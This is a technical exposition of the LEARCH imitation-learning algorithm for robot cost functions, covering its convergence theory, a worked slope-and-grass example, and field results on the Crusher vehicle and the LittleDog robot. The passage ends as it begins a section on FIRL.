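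Ratliff, Bagnell and Srinivasa first tested the exponentiated update in 2007, in *Imitation Learning for Locomotion and Manipulation*, on choosing how a robot hand should grasp an object. The robot picks the best-scoring of 2,496 configurations. Exponentiating the scores does not change which one is best, so the exponential only changed how the margin acted during training. In planning, the exponential also affects which path is chosen, because a planner adds costs along a path. If two cells have log-costs of 0 and 2, their costs are 1 and 7.39, and the planner will cross up to seven of the lower-cost cells to avoid one higher-cost cell.

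Exponentiated gradient descent also has a reputation for coping with many irrelevant features, because it quickly shrinks their weights. In LEARCH, however, the "weights" are the costs at points in feature space. *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) describes the cost functions LEARCH favours as having many small values and a few potentially large ones. This does not make LEARCH good at ignoring irrelevant features, because the weak learner determines whether they enter the cost.

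### What the convergence theorem covers

Let $v=c\,e^{-\lambda g}-c$ be the change that one exact update makes to the cost. Ratliff and colleagues prove, as their Theorem 3.1, that for any positive step $\lambda$ and any gradient $g$ that is not zero everywhere,

$$-\int g(x)\,v(x)\,dx=\int g(x)\,c(x)\big(1-e^{-\lambda g(x)}\big)\,dx\;>\;0 .$$

The left side is the inner product of the update with the negative gradient. When it is positive, the update is a descent direction, though usually not the steepest one.

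The proof uses the function $\varphi(u)=(e^u-1)/u$, with $\varphi(0)=1$. Since $e^u-1$ always has the same sign as $u$, $\varphi$ is positive everywhere. Putting $u=-\lambda g$ gives $1-e^{-\lambda g}=\lambda g\,\varphi(-\lambda g)$, and the integral becomes

$$\lambda\int g(x)^2\,c(x)\,\varphi\big(-\lambda g(x)\big)\,dx .$$

The cost is positive, $\varphi$ is positive, and $g^2$ is positive wherever $g$ is not zero, so the integral is positive.

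Ratliff and colleagues conclude that some range of step sizes always lowers the objective. This follows for a smooth objective, but MMP's objective has kinks, where a step against a subgradient can raise the objective no matter how short the step is.

The larger gap is that LEARCH never takes the exact step. The gradient of MMP's objective is a set of spikes, so LEARCH fits a weak learner $h$ to the spikes and multiplies the cost by $e^{\alpha h}$. For a small step the cost changes by about $\alpha\,c\,h$. Let $r_i$ be the number of planned visits minus the number of demonstrated visits at the visited point $x_i$. Up to a constant, the inner product of the update with the negative gradient is then

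$$\alpha\sum_i r_i\,c(x_i)\,h(x_i),$$

but the fitting step looks for an $h$ that makes $\sum_i r_i h(x_i)$ large, without the factor $c(x_i)$. These sums can have opposite signs. Suppose that the planned path crosses three cells that cost 1 each and the demonstrated path crosses two cells that cost 10 each, and that the weak learner cannot tell the two kinds of cell apart. A classifier would then output $+1$ for all five, since three of the five labels are $+1$. Raising all five costs by 1 per cent adds 0.03 to the planned path and 0.20 to the demonstrated one, so the demonstrated path falls further behind. The weak learner matched the gradient better than chance, and the update still made things worse.

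Ratliff and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover approximate gradients, and they leave open when LEARCH should be expected to do well.

### The algorithm step by step

1. LEARCH takes a set of maps, each with a demonstrated path, a loss field and the base features of every state and action.
2. It sets the log-cost $s_0$ to zero everywhere. Every cell then costs 1.
3. At the start of round $t$ it empties its training set $D$.
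4. For each map it computes the costs $e^{s_t}$, subtracts the loss field, and runs the planner to find the loss-augmented path $\mu_i^*$.
5. For each state and action on the map it adds two records to $D$. Both contain the base features. One has the label $+1$ and the planned path's visitation count as its weight, and the other has the label $-1$ and the demonstrated path's count. Cells that neither path visits get zero weight and drop out.
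6. When it has gone through every map, it trains one regressor or classifier $h_t$ on the whole of $D$.
7. It updates the log-cost: $s_{t+1}=s_t+\alpha_t h_t$.
8. After $T$ rounds it returns the cost function $e^{s_T}$.

The step sizes $\alpha_t$ are either fixed or shrink over time. Ratliff and colleagues often divide a constant by $t+m$ or by its square root, where $m$ controls how quickly the steps shrink at the start. Each round needs only one planner run per map, but unlike MMPBoost, LEARCH does not readjust the weights of earlier trees. Each tree keeps the weight it was added with, so later trees have to correct its errors.

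If the weak learner is a regression tree, the weighted average of the labels in each leaf is

$$\frac{\text{planned visits}-\text{demonstrated visits}}{\text{planned visits}+\text{demonstrated visits}},$$

which always lies between $-1$ and $+1$.

### Four rounds on slope and grass

In the slope-and-grass example, the expert chooses five cells of flat bare ground rather than one of sloping grass (A), three of flat grass rather than four of flat bare ground (B), and three of bare slope rather than four of flat bare ground (C). The weak learner is a full tree that splits on both features, so each terrain type has its own leaf. The step size is 0.5, and the loss is 1 for each cell off the demonstrated route.

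At the start, every cell costs 1. In A, the demonstrated route costs 5, and the alternative costs 1, or 0 after subtracting its loss. In B and C, the demonstrated route costs 3, and the alternative costs 4 minus 4, which is also 0. The planner takes the wrong route each time, so the visits are the same as in MMPBoost's first round:

| Terrain | Planned visits | Demonstrated visits | Leaf output |
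|---|---|---|---|
| Flat bare ground | 8 | 5 | $3/13\approx+0.23$ |
| Flat grass | 0 | 3 | $-1$ |
| Bare slope | 0 | 3 | $-1$ |
| Sloping grass | 1 | 0 | $+1$ |

The update adds half of each output to the log-cost. The new costs are $e^{0.115}=1.12$ for flat bare ground, $e^{-0.5}=0.61$ for flat grass and bare slope, and $e^{0.5}=1.65$ for sloping grass. With these costs the planner still makes all three mistakes on the loss-augmented maps, so the second and third rounds repeat the same update. In the third round the margin is small in B and C, where the demonstrated route costs 1.10 and the alternative costs 1.04 after subtracting its loss.

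In the fourth round, the demonstrated routes in B and C cost 0.67 and the alternatives cost $5.65-4=1.65$, so the planner follows the expert there. It still differs from the expert in A. Flat grass and bare slope now have equal numbers of planned and demonstrated visits, so their leaves output 0. Flat bare ground has five demonstrated visits and no planned ones, so its leaf outputs $-1$. Its log-cost falls from 0.346 to −0.154, while that of sloping grass rises from 1.5 to 2.

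| After round | Flat bare | Flat grass, bare slope | Sloping grass | A: expert's route / other | B and C: expert's route / other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 / 1.00 | 3.00 / 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 0.61 | 1.65 | 5.61 / 1.65 | 1.82 / 4.49 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 2.72 | 6.30 / 2.72 | 1.10 / 5.04 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 0.22 | 4.48 | 7.07 / 4.48 | 0.67 / 5.65 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 7.39 | 4.29 / 7.39 | 0.67 / 3.43 |
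| 9 | 1.26 | 0.03 | 12.18 | 6.32 / 12.18 | 0.09 / 5.06 |

After four rounds, the expert's route has the lowest cost in all three choices. Choice A also meets its full margin, since $7.39-1$ is more than 4.29. B and C do not, because $3.43-4=-0.57$ is less than the expert's cost of 0.67. If training continues with the same step size, every margin holds after nine rounds and the updates stop.

The total margin violation falls from 11 at the start to 2.5 after four rounds and 0.2 after five, climbs back to 2.0 after seven, and reaches zero after nine. Whenever the cost of flat bare ground rises too high for A, it drops sharply, and the margins for B and C are violated again. Smaller steps would damp these swings.

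Silver and colleagues describe a slightly different version of LEARCH. For each feature list, it subtracts the demonstrated visits from the planned ones, then trains on the sign of the difference, weighted by its size. In round one, flat bare ground has a net count of $+3$, so its leaf outputs $+1$ instead of $+0.23$. This version also gets all three choices right after four rounds, with costs of 1, 0.37, 0.37 and 7.39.

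### Stopping early instead of penalising large costs

MMP's objective includes a penalty on large weights. LEARCH drops it and relies on the number of boosting rounds to limit the complexity of the cost function. *Proximal boosting* (2018) calls it surprising that the number of weak learners in gradient boosting controls both how far the optimisation has run and how complex the final predictor is. *Tree-based boosting with functional data* (2021) describes the usual rule as stopping when validation performance starts to get worse. For LEARCH, the validation data would be demonstrated paths held out of training.

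Each regression tree's output lies between $-1$ and $+1$, so after four rounds with a step of 0.5 every log-cost lies between $-2$ and $+2$. The dynamic range, the ratio of the highest cost to the lowest, is then at most $e^4\approx55$. After nine rounds the limit is $e^9$, about 8,100. The actual ratios in the example are 33 after four rounds and 403 after nine.

The extra rounds change behaviour that the demonstrations give little evidence about. After four rounds, flat bare ground costs 3.8 times as much as flat grass, and after nine rounds 42 times as much. A robot using the later costs would cross 41 cells of flat grass to avoid one cell of flat bare ground, but the expert only showed a preference for three cells of grass over four of bare ground. The margins didn't require grass to cost so little either. With flat bare ground at 1.26, flat grass could cost up to 0.35 and still meet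 B's margin. Boosting overshot because each leaf's output depends on the labels in it, not on the size of the remaining violation.

Dropping the penalty also weakens the theoretical support for convergence. *Optimization by gradient boosting* (2017) proves convergence for a wide choice of convex losses, including ones with kinks, but stresses the importance of strong convexity, meaning that the objective curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic. The quadratic penalty gave linear MMP that curvature, and without it MMP's objective is piecewise linear.

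### The log-linear variant

The simplest weak learner is a weighted sum of the base features, $h(x)=u^\top x$. Adding such functions gives another weighted sum, so the cost is $e^{w^\top x}$ with a single weight vector $w$, no matter how many rounds LEARCH runs. Ratliff and colleagues call this the log-linear variant.

Their Theorem 4.1 gives its update. Weighted least squares chooses the $u$ that maximises

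$$u^\top\sum_j r_j x_j-\frac12\,u^\top\Big(\sum_j|r_j|\,x_jx_j^\top\Big)u ,$$

where $j$ runs over the records in $D$ and $r_j$ is the record's label times its weight. Setting the derivative to zero gives $u=C_t^{-1}\sum_j r_jx_j$. The sum is the negative of MMP's subgradient $g_t$ without its penalty term, up to a constant that the step size can absorb. The update is therefore

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\,C_t^{-1}g_t,\qquad C_t=\sum_i F_i\,\mathrm{diag}(\mu_i+\mu_i^*)\,F_i^\top .$$

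The matrix $C_t$ measures how large the features are, and how they vary together, over the cells that either path visits. Multiplying by its inverse, which is called whitening, corrects for the units of the features. If a designer switches one feature from metres to decimetres, its values grow tenfold. In plain gradient descent, its entry in the gradient also grows tenfold, so the feature has 100 times as much influence on the change in the log-cost. With whitening, the change in the log-cost is the same in either unit. Linear MMP makes no such correction, so a feature with a larger range tends to dominate the result.

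For the first round of the slope-and-grass example, with a constant as the first feature and slope and grass as the others,

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}20&4&4\\4&4&1\\4&1&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \sum_j r_jx_j=\begin{pmatrix}-2\\-2\\-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad u\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.09\\-0.47\\-0.47\end{pmatrix}.$$

The fitted function raises the log-cost of flat bare ground in proportion to 0.09. It lowers the log-cost of flat grass and of bare slope in proportion to 0.38 each, and that of sloping grass in proportion to 0.85, although the only sloping grass in the data has the label $+1$.

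More rounds cannot repair this. Let flat grass cost $G$ times as much as flat bare ground and let bare slope cost $S$ times as much. A log-linear cost multiplies the factors, so sloping grass costs $SG$ times as much as flat bare ground. Choice B requires $3G\le4$ and choice C requires $3S\le4$, so

$$SG\;\le\;\frac43\cdot\frac43=\frac{16}{9}\approx1.78,$$

but choice A requires $SG\ge5$. The limit for a linear cost was $5/3$, about 1.67, so the exponential hardly helps here.

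The exponential lets small weights produce a wide range of costs. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 1, and a cell should cost 1 when the feature is 0 and 1,000 when it is 1. A linear cost needs a weight of 999, and a log-linear cost needs 6.9. The effects of separate features also multiply, so three features that each double the cost on their own together raise it eightfold, compared with fourfold in a linear cost.

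Ratliff and colleagues attribute the log-linear variant's success on blurred greyscale images, where linear MMP had chosen nearly straight paths, to dynamic range. The variant also reached a much lower training objective within 20 rounds than linear MMP did in 300. Besides lacking the exponential, linear MMP differed from the variant in using plain subgradient steps with projection and no whitening.

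A second, fairer comparison used a similar navigation problem with richer features, including colour classes, several spectral bands and texture. Ratliff and colleagues trained both costs by boosting linear functions and set a lower bound on the linear cost to keep it positive. The log-linear cost had clearly lower loss on the validation paths. This is only one problem, but the result suggests that the exponential helps even when the features are good.

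Footstep prediction for a four-legged robot also suggests that the exponential helps. In an earlier experiment without it, the learned cost generalised only if the loss stayed between 0 and 1. A later experiment with the exponential worked with a simple squared-distance loss, although it also had better terrain features.

### How many splits a tree needs

A tree with one split tests a single feature, so its output depends on slope alone or on grass alone. Any sum of such trees is a function of slope plus a function of grass. With two yes-or-no features, this is a constant plus a weight for each, so the boosted cost is log-linear and the $16/9$ limit applies after any number of rounds. With a numerical feature such as brightness, their sum can raise the cost inside a band and lower it outside, which a linear function cannot do, but it still cannot make the effect of one feature depend on another.

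A tree with two splits is enough to remove the limit. It can split on slope, then split the sloping cells on grass. If it outputs 1 for sloping grass and 0 for flat ground and bare slope, it equals the conjunction the designer added by hand. If the cost starts at 1 everywhere, adding 1.7 times this tree to the log-cost raises the cost of sloping grass to 5.5 and leaves the other terrain at 1. The expert's route then has the lowest cost in all three choices.

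Boosting does not find that tree on this example, though. A tree with two splits has three leaves, so two of the four terrain types must share one. In round one, the least-squares tree gives flat bare ground and flat grass separate leaves and puts bare slope and sloping grass together (or the mirror image, with slope and grass swapped). This reduces the squared error by 4.69, whereas giving sloping grass its own leaf would reduce it by only 4. The shared leaf has three labels of $-1$ and one of $+1$, so it outputs $-0.5$ and the cost of sloping grass falls.

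If LEARCH grows each tree in the usual way, one best split at a time, later rounds do not recover the loss. Whenever the planner gets all three choices wrong, sloping grass again gets $-0.5$. In the other rounds it gets $+1/7$, but those rounds are too rare to make up for the decreases. They also lower the cost of flat bare ground, which soon makes B and C wrong again. The cost of sloping grass therefore keeps falling, and the robot keeps driving across it. The full tree avoids this because it has an extra leaf.

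Grubb and Bagnell (2011), in *Generalized Boosting Algorithms for Convex Optimization*, showed that plain boosting can fail in a similar way on some objectives with kinks. In their example, the objective is $2|f(x_1)|+|f(x_2)|$, and each weak learner can change $f$ at only one of the two points. The slope is 2 at $x_1$ and 1 at $x_2$, so boosting always picks a learner for $x_1$, even when $f(x_1)$ is almost zero and each step only moves it from one side of zero to the other. It never changes $f(x_2)$, however large the error there. For smooth, strongly convex objectives, they proved that plain boosting converges at a rate that depends on how well the weak learners match the gradient.

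Grubb and Bagnell proposed two repairs. One fits several weak learners in each round, each to the part of the gradient that the earlier ones missed, and increases their number as training goes on. The other fits a single learner per round but carries the unexplained part of the gradient over to the next. With three-leaf trees on slope and grass, the carried-over error would be large enough to give sloping grass its own leaf in the second round. Grubb and Bagnell proved that both repairs converge for any convex objective if the weak learners always do somewhat better than chance. They also tested both on a maximum margin planning problem, with small neural networks as the weak learners, and noted that nobody had yet proved that boosting converges in that setting. They report clear failures of plain boosting only on two classification datasets, where it cycled through the same few weak learners.

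Their proofs do not carry over directly to LEARCH. MMP's objective is convex in the cost but not in the log-cost $s$, because the cost of the planned path enters with a minus sign and $-e^{s}$ is concave. LEARCH therefore lacks linear MMP's guarantee that training ends at the best available cost function.

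## Choosing the learner and handling imperfect demonstrations: LEARCH on robots

LEARCH lets the user choose the weak learner, and it works best when some cost function makes each demonstration the lowest-cost path. Both points mattered on Crusher, a six-wheeled vehicle that can drive over steep slopes, ditches and boulders. Crusher was the test vehicle in a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. In *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2008) adapted LEARCH to make cost maps for Crusher's long-range planner and tested the maps over more than 150 kilometres of driving.

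Before a run, software turns satellite or aerial pictures, elevation maps and airborne laser scans into a grid of base features, and a cost function turns each cell's features into one cost, producing a prior map. While Crusher drives, it merges this map with costs from its own cameras and laser scanners and keeps replanning. A person gives a demonstration for the prior map by drawing a route on the aerial picture.

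### A linear cost with a few trees

Ratliff and colleagues tried four weak learners on this overhead data: linear functions, neural networks, regression trees, and linear functions with an occasional regression tree added as a feature. The nonlinear learners often overfitted, doing better on the training paths and worse on held-out ones. Linear functions with a handful of simple trees did well on both and gave the best results overall. They report this ranking without numbers, so the size of the differences is unknown.

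The combined learner fits linear functions to the labelled cells until the training objective stops falling. It then trains one small regression tree, adds the tree's output to the feature table as a new column, and returns to fitting linear functions. Later rounds can raise, lower or reverse the weight of that column. MMPBoost also added trees as feature columns, but did so in every round.

In the slope-and-grass example, no log-linear cost could match all three of the expert's choices. Adding one tree's output as a feature makes a match possible, even with the three-leaf tree that wrongly lowered the cost of sloping grass when LEARCH added it directly to the log-cost. The constant, slope, grass and the tree's output are four linearly independent features for four terrain types, so the weights can be chosen to give each type any positive cost.

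The overfitting happens because the labels come only from cells along two paths per demonstration, as in MMPBoost, and here a cell can have dozens of features while there may be only a few dozen demonstrations. A tree can lower the cost of a patch of unusual ground just because one drawn path happened to cross it, and this can happen again in every boosting round. A linear function has only one weight per feature, so it has to follow trends that hold across many cells.

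Silver and colleagues measured this trade-off when they trained a cost function for Crusher's onboard sensors. Loss on held-out drives fell as they added the first few trees, then rose as they added more. The effect was small, with all losses for zero to nine trees between roughly 0.57 and 0.61.

The mostly linear cost is also faster to compute. A log-linear cost needs only one weighted sum per cell, while a cost boosted from trees requires evaluating every tree. At a resolution of 60 centimetres, a test site of 60 square kilometres has about 167 million cells. Onboard, the software has to recompute costs continuously as new sensor data arrive. The mostly linear cost also resembles the ones engineers had been writing by hand, which Ratliff and colleagues describe as generally linear with a few special cases.

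### Counting cells the way the planner does

LEARCH raises or lowers the cost of a cell according to its visitation counts. With a basic A* planner, each cell on a path counts once. Other planners need different counts, because a cell's count should equal the change in the path's total cost when the cell's cost rises by one unit. For instance, many planners on a square grid multiply a cell's cost by $\sqrt2$ when the path crosses it diagonally, so a diagonal crossing should add $\sqrt2$ to the count.

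Crusher's long-range planner, Field D*, lets a path cross the edge of a cell at any point, so the distance travelled inside a cell can be anything up to $\sqrt2$ cell widths. It also allows for the size of the vehicle by averaging the costs within a set radius of each cell. If $d_x$ is the distance travelled through cell $x$, and $W(x,y)$ is the weight that the planner gives to a nearby cell $y$ when the vehicle is at $x$, the path costs

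$$\sum_x d_x\sum_y W(x,y)\,c(y),\qquad\text{so the count for cell } y \text{ is}\qquad \sum_x d_x\,W(x,y).$$

Suppose the planner averages cost over a 3×3 block of cells, and a straight path runs right beside a rock. The rock lies inside the block at three successive steps and contributes a ninth of its cost each time, so its count is $1/3$. Without this adjustment, its count would be zero, and LEARCH would ignore a rock that affects the planner's path cost.

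Some planners use the highest cost in the block instead of the average. Only the highest-cost cell should then receive a count, and which cell that is depends on the current cost function. The objective is no longer convex in the cost, and Silver and colleagues warn that starting from a different initial cost function may significantly change the result.

The case for adjusting the counts rests on this derivation. Neither Ratliff and colleagues nor Silver and colleagues report a comparison with unadjusted counts.

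### Demonstrations that no cost function can reproduce

Suppose a driver crosses a meadow in 12 cells where the planner needs 10, and all the cells have the same features. With any positive cost per cell, the 12-cell path has a higher total cost than the 10-cell path. LEARCH still counts 12 demonstrated visits against 10 planned ones and lowers the cost of grass. It does so again in every later round, because lowering the cost does not lengthen the planner's path.

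Such demonstrations are common. People often draw routes a few per cent longer than necessary, stay farther from an obstacle than the planner's averaging radius can explain, or go left around an obstacle when right would be slightly shorter. These demonstrations can also interfere with learning from others. In an illustration with three training paths, one took a needlessly wide detour over grass, which pushed the cost of grass so low that the planner could no longer reproduce one of the other two.

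The repair is to scale the two sets of counts before comparing them. Let $U_*$ list the planned path's visitation counts for each combination of base features, and let $U_e$ list the demonstration's. The plain direction of change is $U_*-U_e$. Ratliff and colleagues replace it with the normalised gradient step

$$\frac{U_*}{\|U_*\|}-\frac{U_e}{\|U_e\|},$$

where $\|U\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared counts. In the meadow, both terms equal 1 and the step is zero, so the cost of grass stays where it is.

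Their Theorem 4.2 says that the normalised direction has a positive inner product with the plain one, except when the two lists of counts are proportional. Multiplying out gives

$$\Big\langle U_*-U_e,\;\frac{U_*}{\|U_*\|}-\frac{U_e}{\|U_e\|}\Big\rangle=\|U_*\|+\|U_e\|-\langle U_*,U_e\rangle\Big(\frac1{\|U_*\|}+\frac1{\|U_e\|}\Big).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\langle U_*,U_e\rangle$ is at most $\|U_*\|\,\|U_e\|$, so the subtracted term is at most $\|U_e\|+\|U_*\|$. The whole expression is therefore at least zero, and it equals zero only when the lists are proportional. In that case, if the demonstration is the longer path, every positive cost function gives the planned path a lower total cost, so leaving the costs unchanged makes sense. Like LEARCH's own descent theorem, this result applies to the exact gradient, before LEARCH fits a weak learner to it.

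Silver and colleagues instead divide each list by its total number of visits. They state the same theorem for this version, but their proof covers only proportional counts, and the theorem can fail for other counts. Suppose the demonstration crosses 16 cells of grass and 4 of road, while the planned path crosses 9 of grass and 1 of road. The plain direction is $-7$ for grass and $-3$ for road. The normalised direction compares shares of each route. The planned path is 90 per cent grass and the demonstration is 80 per cent, so this direction is $+0.1$ for grass and $-0.1$ for road. The inner product of the two directions is $-0.7+0.3=-0.4$.

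The normalised direction is still more useful here. The demonstration covers more of both kinds of ground, so no positive cost function could make it the lower-cost path, but the driver spent a larger share of the route on the road. Ratliff and colleagues report that the two ways of normalising gave similar results in practice.

Silver and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether normalisation helps because human demonstrations contain detours. In the first, a planner generated the demonstrations from a known cost function, so all of them were achievable, and training worked about equally well with and without normalisation. In the second, people drew the paths, and normalisation gave significantly better results on held-out paths. Both results are consistent with that explanation. Normalisation also lowered the held-out loss when they trained on data from the onboard sensors.

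### Corridors around noisy paths

A drawn path can also contain small errors. If someone draws a route slightly too close to some trees, the planner's averaging radius will include them, and LEARCH will learn too low a cost for trees. The corridor constraint treats a drawn path as approximately right, requiring the lowest-cost path overall to stay within a chosen distance of the demonstration but not to match it exactly.

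In each round, LEARCH now runs the planner twice per demonstration. One run covers the whole loss-augmented map, as before. The other uses the plain costs and may enter only cells inside the corridor, and its path supplies the demonstrated visitation counts. Silver and colleagues show an example in which two drawn paths ran too close to trees, which kept the learned cost of trees too low for the planner to reproduce one of the paths. With corridors, the learned cost of trees was three times as high on average, high enough for the planner to reproduce that path.

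With corridors, LEARCH's objective is no longer convex even in the cost itself. The demonstrated path's cost used to enter the objective as a plain sum, which is linear in the cell costs, but it is now the minimum over all paths in the corridor, which is concave. As a result, LEARCH can learn the wrong preference from a single demonstration. For example, a corridor might contain both the road that the driver followed and a slightly shorter ditch. At the start, when every cell has a cost of 1, the planner picks the ditch as the best path in the corridor, and LEARCH lowers the cost of ditches, which favors the ditch even more in later rounds. Ratliff and colleagues acknowledge such cases but found the results satisfactory whenever they used more than a few demonstrations, presumably because the other paths correct the mistake.

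Ratliff and colleagues tested corridors of up to about 15 cells on overhead data. Only narrow corridors lowered the loss on held-out paths, since a wide corridor smooths away what the driver demonstrated. The gain was much smaller for the onboard sensors, where all the validation losses lay between 0.588 and 0.604 across corridor widths from zero to about 180 centimetres. The designer can choose the width by checking the loss on held-out paths. They also suggest corridors that narrow at important points, or several separate corridors for equally good routes, but report no tests of either.

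### Learned maps against engineered maps

The main offline test compared a learned cost map with one that engineers had already made for a site of about 60 square kilometres. The engineers had trained a classifier to sort the satellite imagery into terrain classes, then set a cost for each class by hand. A member of the Crusher team who had not worked directly on overhead costs drew the validation paths. The loss averages, over the cells of the planned path, a score that rises from 0 on the drawn path towards 1 far from it. The loss was 0.675 for the engineered map and 0.551 for the learned one.

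Silver and colleagues describe the learned map's loss as 23 per cent less than the engineered map's, but the reduction is 18 per cent, because the engineered loss is 23 per cent above the learned one. The learned map was better, though a loss of 0.551 means that its routes still strayed well away from the drawn ones.

A timed test on a smaller site of 2 square kilometres helps explain the gain. The engineered map took 40 minutes of labelling and 20 minutes of tuning, and had a loss of 0.56. Drawing paths took 12 minutes, and the map learned from them had a loss of 0.43. When Silver and colleagues ran LEARCH on the same paths with only the classifier's five outputs as features, the loss was 0.52. Learning therefore set the five costs better than hand tuning did, but most of the improvement came from giving LEARCH the full set of features, which the classifier had compressed into five classes.

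### The field runs

Ratliff and colleagues report two field comparisons, run several months apart at different sites. In each, Crusher drove the same course with the learned prior map and with the engineered one. On the second course, it also drove without any prior map.

| Run | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course 1, learned map | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
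| Course 1, engineered map | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| Course 2, learned map | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| Course 2, engineered map | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| Course 2, no prior map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned map, Crusher drove 2 to 3 per cent farther than with the engineered map, but its average speed was higher. Its total cost was 23 per cent lower on the first course and 15 per cent lower on the second, and the highest cost it encountered was much lower on both. On the second course, Crusher crossed worse ground at one point with the engineered map than it did with no prior map, although the engineered map still lowered the total cost.

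The costs in the table come from Crusher's onboard perception system, whose cost function engineers had tuned by hand. The system senses the ground in much finer detail than a satellite does and had performed well in many tests, so its costs are a reasonable measure of risk. But it also helped steer the vehicle, and its costs reflect the engineers' preferences. The learned map had no special advantage under this scoring, since LEARCH learned it from drawn paths rather than onboard costs.

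There are also very few runs, only one per map on each course. Silver and colleagues treated each stretch between two waypoints as an independent trial and found the improvement significant at the 5 per cent level for average cost and at the 10 per cent level for speed. Stretches of the same drive share weather, site and map, so they are not independent, and the significance is probably overstated.

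Crusher's routine use of learned maps is better evidence that they were dependable than the two comparisons are. LEARCH became the default way of making prior maps in 2007 and 2008, and Crusher used those maps for more than 600 kilometres of autonomous driving monitored by the programme's sponsor, plus hundreds of kilometres of other field testing. The courses were up to 20 kilometres long, with waypoints 200 to 1,000 metres apart, at sites across the continental United States. These drives had no control group, so they do not show how much better the learned maps were.

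### Costs for Crusher's own sensors

The map from onboard sensors changes as the vehicle moves and covers only the ground nearby. *Perceptual Interpretation for Autonomous Navigation through Dynamic Imitation Learning* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2009) extended LEARCH to this setting, and *Applied Imitation Learning for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Natural Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2009) applied it to both kinds of data. An operator drives Crusher by remote control, and the software turns each moment of the drive into a separate example, with the sensor map at that moment and the rest of the drive as the demonstration. LEARCH learns only from cells within sensor range. Beyond that range, the planner uses the prior map or an assumed cost, which LEARCH does not change.

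As in the MMPBoost driving experiment, the recorded path may differ from what the operator planned at the time, for instance when he drove into a dead end and turned back. Silver and colleagues therefore first trained a separate cost function on each drive, using more complex learners than they intended to use in the end. They discarded the moments that even this flexible cost function fitted unusually badly, because these were probably inconsistent with the rest. In a test on one drive, discarding about 10 per cent of the moments improved the fit to the remainder, as expected, and slightly lowered the loss on separate validation drives.

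Crusher's local planner posed another problem because it chooses among a small set of short manoeuvres and replans rapidly, so no single manoeuvre matches what the operator did. Silver and colleagues trained three cost functions to address this. They trained the first with the long-range planner, which ignores the vehicle's turning limits, and the second with the local planner. They also used the local planner for the third, but first replaced each demonstration with the available manoeuvre that had the lowest average cost under a preliminary cost function, with a penalty that favoured progress towards the goal.

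They compared these with the engineered cost function over 295 stretches of driving each, more than 150 kilometres in all.

| Cost function | Average commanded speed (m/s) | Average turning rate (°/s) | Motor current (A) | Safety stops per stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | 3.24 | 6.56 | 7.53 | 0.027 |
| Long-range planner | 3.34 | 4.96 | 7.11 | 0.054 |
| Local planner | 3.28 | 5.93 | 7.35 | 0.034 |
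| Local planner, demonstrations replaced | 3.39 | 5.08 | 7.02 | 0.030 |

With the cost function from the long-range planner, Crusher drove too boldly because the costs were too low to make the local planner swerve in time. The rates in the last column work out to 8, 16, 10 and 9 stops, and only the 16 differs significantly from the engineered system's 8. With replaced demonstrations, Crusher drove significantly faster, turned less and put less strain on its motors. Silver and colleagues judged it about as safe as the engineered system, but there were too few stops to detect a modest difference in safety.

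Learning the cost function from demonstrations took much less labour than tuning it by hand. Over more than three years, engineers had made 145 recorded changes to the structure of the onboard cost function and more than 300 to its parameters. Silver and colleagues estimated that this work took hundreds of hours or more. The training drives covered about 3 kilometres and took a few hours. Both approaches relied on base features that people had designed.

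These costs describe the ground, but a driver also has preferences about motion, such as avoiding sharp turns. In *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2012) extended the approach to driving styles and manoeuvres. They reported better driving than hand tuning, with less expert effort, both in simulation and on a real vehicle.

### Footsteps and grasps

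Ratliff and colleagues also used LEARCH for decisions that involve no path. In footstep prediction, a person steered the four-legged LittleDog robot across rough ground by remote control, and LEARCH learned from this to choose where the next foot should land. It scored 961 candidate footholds in a 31-by-31 grid and picked the best. The base features described how far the robot would have to stretch, how stable its stance would be, and the shape of the ground under the foot. The weak learners were small neural networks with 15 hidden units. Ratliff and colleagues say they usually average several such networks to reduce random variation.

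The results are pictures that compare the predicted foothold with the one the operator chose on held-out examples. On rocky ground the predictions favour cracks, as the operator did, and on flat ground the costs reflect only reach and stability. The paper reports no average error and no comparison with another method.

The grasping experiment had even less data, with only 23 grasps that a person demonstrated in simulation using a three-fingered hand. For a given direction of approach, the 2,496 configurations differed in the hand's rotation, the spread of its fingers and how far it backed off from the object before closing them. The weak learners were neural networks with three hidden units, and the inputs were 15 numbers summarising the shape of the object near the fingertips and palm. The loss measured the distance between the fingertips of two grasps under the best pairing of fingers,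 so grasps that differed only in which finger went where counted as the same.

Ratliff and colleagues trained on 22 grasps, predicted the remaining one, and show ten such predictions beside the human's choices. Most look sensible. According to their 2007 account, one unusual grasp would have been reasonable on a rigid object, but the features carried no information about which parts might bend or break. In the overhead experiments, loss on held-out paths had revealed overfitting in neural networks. Neither experiment here reports a held-out loss, and the pictures alone cannot show whether the networks overfitted again.

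## FIRL: building reward features from logical conjunctions

FIRL, short for "feature construction for inverse reinforcement learning" (Levine, Popovic and Koltun, 2010), alternates between two steps. It first finds a reward that explains the demonstrations, even if the current features cannot express it. It then builds new features that come closer to expressing that reward. MMPBoost and LEARCH combine these steps by training a weak learner on the difference between planned and demonstrated paths and using its output directly in the cost. FIRL's features are conjunctions, such as "slope and grass", so a person can read them.

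### What FIRL starts from

FIRL needs to know every part of the Markov decision process except the reward, including the transition probabilities. MMP also needs a model, since its planner has to know where each action leads. *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (2013) proposed methods that don't need a model, and counted knowing the model as an advantage for FIRL and the other methods it compared them with.

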